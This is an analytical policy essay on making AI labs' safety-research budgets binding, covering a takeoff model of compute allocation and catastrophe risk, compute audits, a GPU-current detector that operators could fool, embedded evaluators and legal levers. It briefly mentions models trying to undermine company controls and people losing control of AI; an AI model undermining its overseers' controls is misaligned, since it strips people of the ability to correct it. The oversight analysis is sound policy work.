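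Prepaid compute is more useful when a capability arrives early, because every team may then want chips at once. Gan notes that Anthropic gets most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips, so a safety team with cash might still wait a long time for compute. But unused chip time can't be stored, and chips reserved years ahead may not suit the research when the team gets them.

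A better option may be a right to use a stated share of the lab's own chips whenever one of the release conditions holds. This right costs the lab little until a condition is met. It would be worth little if the lab went bankrupt, so it can't replace the cash.

### Gan's model of safety compute

Dollars matter less if chips are the real limit. Gan models how a regulator should divide one lab's compute during a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. The model leaves out revenue. In the reference case, 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. (The 10 percent rule in the table has the same ratio of safety to capability research.) Total compute doubles every six months, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

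The model has three main parts:

- **Capability** advances with the square root of the compute used for capability research, and faster as the models improve. If the lab halves research's share, the takeoff lasts about 22 months instead of 18.
- **Safety knowledge**, *S*, grows every month by σ × (½ + ½√(*s* ÷ 5%)), where *s* is safety's share of compute and σ measures how productive safety research is. The first ½ is the learning that needs no dedicated compute.
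- **Danger** at any moment is (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*). Here *h* is the danger from having a model of a given ability in use, *k* is the danger from each step to a stronger one, and speed is how fast capability is advancing.

Gan defines a catastrophe as people permanently losing control of AI. The chance of one is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the danger summed over the whole takeoff.

The risk figures are assumptions. The AI Futures Project's example gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in the reference case and a 40 percent chance under a stricter safety regime. Gan treats the lower figure as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and chose σ to reproduce it. With that value of σ, about eight months of safety research at the reference share halves all later danger. The model can't be evidence that safety research works well, because the choice of σ already assumes that it does.

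Gan also tried lower starting risks. The best plan that takes compute only from customers reduces a 10 percent starting chance of catastrophe to about 5 percent, and a 5 percent chance to about 2.6 percent.

### Should customers or capability research pay?

Gan's regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5 percent of the value they would have got during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers at a constant rate, safety's share of compute rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and customers' share falls to 35.2 percent. Safety researchers then learn roughly 36 percent faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

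From there, the regulator could take another percentage point from either capability research or customers. Taking it from capability research reduces the danger by 25 percent more, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time. But it also delays the end of the takeoff by about three days, and customers wait longer for the best models.

How much that wait matters depends on whether customers can use the research chips afterwards. If they can use all of them, customers' share of compute jumps to 95 percent when the takeoff ends. Delay then does more harm, so the compute for extra safety should come from customers. If the chips don't suit customers' work, their share stays at 45 percent, and the compute should come from capability research. The two options are equally good if customers' share after the takeoff is 63.5 percent.

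Where a lab should get extra safety compute also depends on how it already divides its compute. If capability research has more than 64 percent, the extra should come from there regardless of what happens to the chips later, because losing one percentage point hardly slows that research. Gan concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was not for paying customers. The conclusion is tentative because not all of that spending was for research, and the equivalent figure for 2025 was only 62 percent, below that threshold.

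A slump would make the choice easier. In the model, customers get no value from compute they can't use, so a lab could give safety researchers the chips that departing customers leave idle without hurting the remaining customers. Capability researchers would miss the chance to use those chips but would keep the ones they already had.

### Why early spending helps

Timing makes a large difference in Gan's model. At the same cost to customers, the best constant share for safety leaves a 58 percent chance of catastrophe, and the best plan that spends heavily at the start leaves 51 percent. A simpler version of that plan leaves 52 percent. It gives safety about 26 percent of compute until capability is 30 percent of the way to the endpoint, then returns to 5 percent.

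Safety research done early reduces danger at every later stage. Customers also lose less when a lab gives that research a given share of its compute early, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models then.

Part of this advantage comes from assuming that safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. If the amount also matters, researchers learn more from the same share later, when the lab has more chips, and the case for spending early is weaker.

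A floor on safety compute would still allow early spending if it were set slightly below the starting level. The best plan reduces safety's share of compute from over a third to 5 percent over about 15 months, but by then the lab has more than five times as many chips. Five percent of that larger total is only about 15 percent less compute than a third of the original total.

### Committing before anyone knows how well safety research works

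A lab might want to know how useful safety research is before promising it a share. In Gan's test, the regulator has to choose one constant split of compute without knowing which of 13 versions of the model is true. In some versions, safety research is much less productive. In others, its results don't carry over well to stronger models, or danger continues after the takeoff.

In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, choosing a split early barely raises the chance of catastrophe, which is never more than 0.28 percentage points higher than with the best constant split for that version. In these versions, the cost of each split to customers is known in advance, and the order of the splits from safest to most dangerous changes very little.

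In the other three versions, a unit of safety compute also advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. An early commitment can then raise the chance of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points if customers can use all the freed chips. This happens because the regulator chooses too little safety work. That work also speeds up progress, so customers lose less from it than expected, and the regulator could have chosen more.

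This is a good argument for promising safety a share of compute now and starting early. But Gan compares constant splits only with each other, and a plan that spends more early does better than any of them. Compute in the model also doubles every six months with no slumps, so the model can't show whether a lab would keep its promise when sales fell.

### Would a guaranteed budget go to waste?

A team that has to spend a fixed sum by December may fund weak projects just to use it up. A lab could avoid this by letting the team move unspent money into the reserve. The reserve would need a limit, such as 12 months of spending. Without one, managers could keep the promise by saving money that researchers need now.

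Nuclear decommissioning funds have had little known misuse. An assessment of NRC oversight, commissioned by the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), lists four cases in 2023 and 2024 in which owners spent decommissioning money on something else. These cases total $266,000, compared with the $11.5 billion held for reactors already in decommissioning, but NRC staff rarely use spot-checks and may have missed others.

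Cost control is less impressive. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 49 of the 62 reports that the assessment could compare. The owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as a change in timing, in 38 of those reports and none in the other 11. Protecting money from other uses evidently doesn't ensure people spend it well.

### Does safety lack people and ideas more than money?

This objection is stronger, and Gan's assumptions partly support it. Under them, nearly tripling safety's share of compute speeds up safety learning by only about a third. If nine tenths of that learning needed no dedicated compute, adding compute would help even less.

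But if safety research is short of ideas, taking compute from capability research is the better choice under the model, whatever happens to the chips later. Slower progress gives researchers more time to have ideas, and extra compute doesn't. A shortage of ideas is therefore a poor reason to spend less on safety.

If experienced people are scarce, a steady budget also matters more than a large one, because a lab can buy chips again after a slump but may not be able to hire back a team that has left. The spending floor therefore suits salaries best, and it is better to set the team's chips as a share of the compute used for capability research.

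### Would a floor discourage generous promises?

A lab that can never lower its safety budget has good reason to be slow to raise it. In the example, excellent results in year 6 alone make $3.2 billion a permanent minimum. Managers who foresee this might promise 3 percent of revenue instead of 4.

A softer floor, such as 80 percent of the highest past budget, could help. In year 5 it would guarantee $1.92 billion, and the reserve would have to add only $0.12 billion. Researchers would face a 20 percent cut but still have more than the $1.8 billion they would get under a strict floor with a 3 percent promise. The lab could also promise the floor for three years at a time, though it would then have regular chances to drop it.

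### What if the lab goes bankrupt?

A bankrupt lab can't keep paying 4 percent of its revenue or honour a floor, but money it has already placed in a trust is much safer. When FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned nuclear plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, filed for bankruptcy in 2018, the NRC's procedure was to have the Department of Justice protect the decommissioning funds in court. A reorganised company later took over the plants, and their existing funds were due to go with them, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

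Promises from the parent company were less secure. The bankrupt subsidiaries tried to release the parent from much of its responsibility for cleaning up coal and nuclear plants. Canary Media's *Coal, nuclear cleanup costs central to FirstEnergy’s rejected bankruptcy plan* reports that the NRC and several environmental agencies objected. The plan failed, but money in a trust wouldn't have depended on that outcome.

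Governments can also back nuclear funds. Ministers estimate that the state could have to pay £12 billion in the worst case for Sizewell C, a power station under construction in England, according to a statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025). No government has promised to pay for an AI lab's safety work, so the lab's reserve would have to be large enough on its own.

If the invented lab collapsed at the start of year 5, its $1.1 billion reserve would pay for five and a half months of the full safety budget, or almost two years of a team a quarter the size. A failed lab's models, like a closed reactor, can still do harm, so people would have to protect them from theft until a responsible buyer took them over or the trustee had them deleted.

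## Who could hold a lab to its spending rule?

A lab can meet a safety quota without doing more safety research by counting work it already does, such as making models follow instructions more reliably, as safety research. A lab that has promised 10 percent of its research compute to safety but uses only 6 percent can report 11 percent by reclassifying a team that uses another 5 percent.

This can happen without anyone lying, because so much research advances both safety and capability. In one model by the AI Futures Project, a lab uses 25 percent of its compute for safety research, which is assumed to advance capability as much as another 5 percent used directly for capability research. A regulator would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, since the lab knows far more about each project.

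### Make the lab publish the research

That model comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 plan for American regulation. It proposes a legal minimum share of compute for safety research that the lab must publish:

- The minimum starts at about 5 percent of all the lab's compute, low enough to do little harm if the lab really used it for capability research.
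- The lab publishes all results and code from that compute, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal how its models are built.
- Researchers can ask outside auditors for permission to keep more secret. The auditors see the full records and make sure that the lab publishes any capability advances.
- Once the system produces safety progress without too much capability progress, the government raises the minimum to about 25 percent.

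A lab could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

Having to publish the work removes most of a lab's reason to relabel it, because a lab that finds a better training method with this compute pays for the whole discovery and then has to share it with its competitors. Auditors mostly have to check whether the lab published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

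A lab could still fill the quota with dull experiments not worth keeping secret. It might also avoid using its newest code in research it has to publish, which would make the results less relevant to its newest models. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this second problem and is unsure how much secrecy to allow.

Anthropic's safety compute was very roughly 4 percent of its total in mid-2026, so the plan's initial 5 percent requirement would mainly change how much the company publishes. The later 25 percent requirement would be a far bigger change. The plan also reserves at least 70 percent for serving customers, which leaves 5 percent for capability research.

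### Audit the chips

Dean and Larsen propose audited compute reports that could come out every two weeks. The lab would convert hours on different chips into a common unit and use both AI and people to sort its logged jobs into categories. Each report would list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and include an estimate of the error.

Each report's random sample of work not classed as capability research might cover 30 projects, drawn in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of that compute goes to mislabelled capability research, the chance that the sample includes none of it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If only a fiftieth does, the chance is 55 percent. The sample would therefore probably expose large-scale mislabelling, provided that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

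Dean and Larsen list seven ways to cheat in their plan. They especially worry about misclassifying capability research and using compute outside the company, because a lab could drift into either without anyone intending to deceive. For example, a lab could pay another firm to generate training data, and the chips used would not appear in the lab's logs. Dean and Larsen want each report to state that the lab is doing neither. Executives could still lie, and staff could hide work from the executives.

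Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand a lab determined to cheat. Their estimate of a 6 percent error assumes additional auditing. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a lab that reports 15 percent for capability research might really be using 21 percent, which is tolerable. But a lab that reports 4 percent for safety might be doing no safety research at all. Audits of this accuracy would be much better at enforcing a 25 percent minimum than at checking the shares labs seem to spend today.

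Sensors could help find work missing from the logs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing to an AI chip and trained a detector on what the chip draws when it is idle or running a finished model. The detector caught all 188 attempts to hide training by alternating it with permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too little data to estimate the rate well. An operator could also defeat the detector by secretly training a model while the auditor was recording what permitted work looks like. The method only distinguishes training from other uses, so it can't show whether the training was for safety.

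### Count doubtful work as capability research

An auditor also needs a definition of capabilities activities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want one that still works when labs reframe their projects to get around it, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. They start from the simplest definition, which counts everything an AI company does, and allow exceptions, including some narrowly defined safety work. They count doubtful cases as capabilities activities because they consider it much worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to include work that doesn't.

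A strict definition of safety research suits a limit on capability research better than a minimum for safety. A lab that uses 6 percent of its research compute for work that is clearly about safety and 14 percent for work that serves both purposes would report 6 percent under the strict definition and 20 percent under a loose one. If it had to reach 10 percent under the strict definition, it might replace useful mixed research with less useful projects that are clearly about safety. Even so, a low minimum with a strict definition is probably better than a high minimum with a loose one, which the lab could meet by relabeling other research as safety work.

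### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators now work inside both leading labs, but only Anthropic has said they will monitor how it divides its compute. Anthropic promised them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams' access, and in October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The evaluators may therefore be able to check whether the 6 percent safety share is right, but they can't make Anthropic raise it.

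The four organisations that OpenAI announced in November have other assignments, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and the evaluators' own announcements:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine the company's controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
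- Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks.

None of these assignments covers how much OpenAI spends on safety.

The access is also narrower than Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts it with the "employee level" access he had offered, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but makes the same criticism. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any further access and can request redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

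Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That would be a serious obstacle to checking a budget, because an evaluator looking for relabelled work would rely heavily on researchers to explain what their projects are really for.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific claims a developer makes. This approach could work well for spending. For example, an evaluator with the chip logs could test the claim "We used 10 percent of our research compute for safety last quarter." Apollo warns that evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions.

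### Boards and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

A board can adopt a spending floor at one meeting and drop it at the next. Anthropic's board has an unusual check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors and whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, as Fortune reported when the company filed to go public. The Trust could replace directors who abandoned a safety budget, but that is a drastic response to a budget cut. The board only has to consult the Trust when it changes the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls voluntary. Anthropic could give the Trust a veto over cuts to a spending floor, which would make the floor much harder to drop.

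OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. When the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, the company agreed that its directors would consider only its mission, not profit, in safety and security decisions. That agreement sets no level of spending, but it is a useful precedent. Officials got a binding promise because OpenAI needed them to allow the restructuring.

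### Shareholders and securities law

Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its founders on most matters. But Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so they can sue if its directors neglect its stated purpose. Because the company is listed, they need only $2 million worth of shares to do so, which was about 17,000 shares in early December. They would probably lose a case about the size of the safety budget, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

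Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, however much or little they spend on safety. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle the US securities regulator's charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after a fatal crash. If Anthropic told investors that safety had received 6 percent of its research compute when the true figure was 2 percent, it could face a similar case. A promise to spend 6 percent next year would carry much less legal risk, because the law gives considerable protection to forecasts and plans that come with suitable warnings. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements, such as a company saying it is "committed to safety".

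Shareholders who sue for damages usually have to show that they lost money, but a cut in safety spending may raise profits for years. Securities law is therefore most useful for keeping published figures accurate, which is why Dean and Larsen want compute reports included in companies' financial disclosures.

### Contracts

A contract is probably the strongest protection available without a new law, because a lab can't rewrite it alone, but the other party has to care about enforcing it. Lenders mainly want their money back, and injuries tend to rise after lenders gain power over a struggling company. Large customers could demand a spending floor and the right to see audit results, but they have more reason to care about the product they buy than about research on future models. Investors have the most influence while a lab is raising money. Anthropic expected to spend part of its $65 billion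 round on safety research, but that expectation didn't oblige it to do so.

The best party for the lab to contract with may be the independent trustee who holds its safety reserve. The contract could require the lab to pay any shortfall to outside researchers. A lab with a floor of $600 million that spent only $400 million would owe them $200 million, so it would save nothing by underspending. Donors who give stock or money for safety research could add a similar condition to their gifts.

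### Does any law require safety spending?

Neither California's main AI safety law nor the European Union's rules for general-purpose models set a level of safety spending. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. A developer that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

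If a lab put a spending floor in its SB 53 framework, the floor could become legally binding because the lab has a duty to follow the framework. But the lab could change the framework as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fine for breaking the framework is also tiny compared with the possible savings, since Anthropic's safety compute cost very roughly $245 million in one quarter. Dean and Larsen see the framework as only a starting point for compute reports, and want to move the reports as soon as possible to a channel with real liability.

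The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The accompanying code of practice comes closest to a spending rule, because companies that sign it agree to give the people who manage serious risks appropriate resources, including money, staff and compute. The code sets no amount, but a regulator could reasonably ask a lab that had halved its safety team why the smaller team was still enough.

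A law that set a minimum share would need people to check that labs comply. California's legislature has passed SB 813, under which the state would certify independent AI verifiers by 2028 (Stan 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). Much of the other groundwork is missing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that unless someone works out now how to enforce limits on the speed of AI development, policymakers will later turn to a flawed version.

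### What enforcement would cost

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some research secret, and so does the public when the research shows how to get around a weapons filter. Evaluators bound by confidentiality can protect those secrets, but outsiders must then trust their conclusions without seeing the evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared internal models and private information, then decided which of that information METR could publish. Spending totals are easier to disclose than research results because they reveal little about how a model works.

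Legal categories also go out of date. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 needed fewer. A rule that sets a minimum share of compute for safety could favour experiments that use many chips over work that depends mainly on skilled people. Regulators would need to revise the categories regularly, and each revision would give labs another chance to lobby for looser ones.

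Audits take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. One investigation used $400,000 worth of AI, according to Stan, and METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used credits that OpenAI paid for. Spending $400,000 is trivial for OpenAI but would take 8 percent of revenue at a start-up earning $5 million. SB 53's framework requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a spending law could also exempt smaller developers. Smaller labs near the frontier could donate a share of their compute to a common research pool.

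An American law would not bind foreign competitors. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. A 5 percent minimum for safety would slow American labs far less than halting development would. The group also argues that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies, because they learn from American models and methods. These estimates are rough, and the group favours slowing down, but competition with China is a much better argument against a long halt than against a modest safety budget.

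### What a credible escape clause needs

A spending rule with no exceptions might push a lab towards bankruptcy or lead it to abandon the rule. But exceptions can be too broad, as in Britain's aid law, which has allowed a cut described as temporary to last more than five years.

A credible clause would start with a reason that outsiders can check, such as a 25 percent fall in audited revenue over six months. "Difficult market conditions" would be too vague. The lab should publish the reason, the amount it intends to cut and the research it will stop. Anthropic already keeps a public archive of safety goals it has completed or meaningfully changed, with dated explanations, and a lab could record budget changes the same way.

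Someone outside the lab should then decide whether the condition holds. The trustee or an auditor could judge a fall in revenue. A clause about competitors is harder to judge, because a lab can't see how much its rivals spend on safety. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to compare the two if both agreed to let it use what it learns at one to judge the other.

The exception also needs an end date. It could lapse after six months unless the outside judge renewed it, and the full floor would then return automatically. In the meantime, a lower floor would keep the core of the team together. For example, a lab with a floor of $600 million a year might be allowed to spend at a rate of $300 million a year for six months, which would save it $150 million. It could then have two years to make up that amount.

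None of this will help if rewriting the spending rule is easier than using the exception. Anthropic, for example, changed its old policy without using the escape clause. A lab could prevent this by requiring a year's notice before any change that weakens its spending rule. It could still use the exception immediately if it were in real trouble, but if only its priorities had changed, it would have to keep paying for another year.
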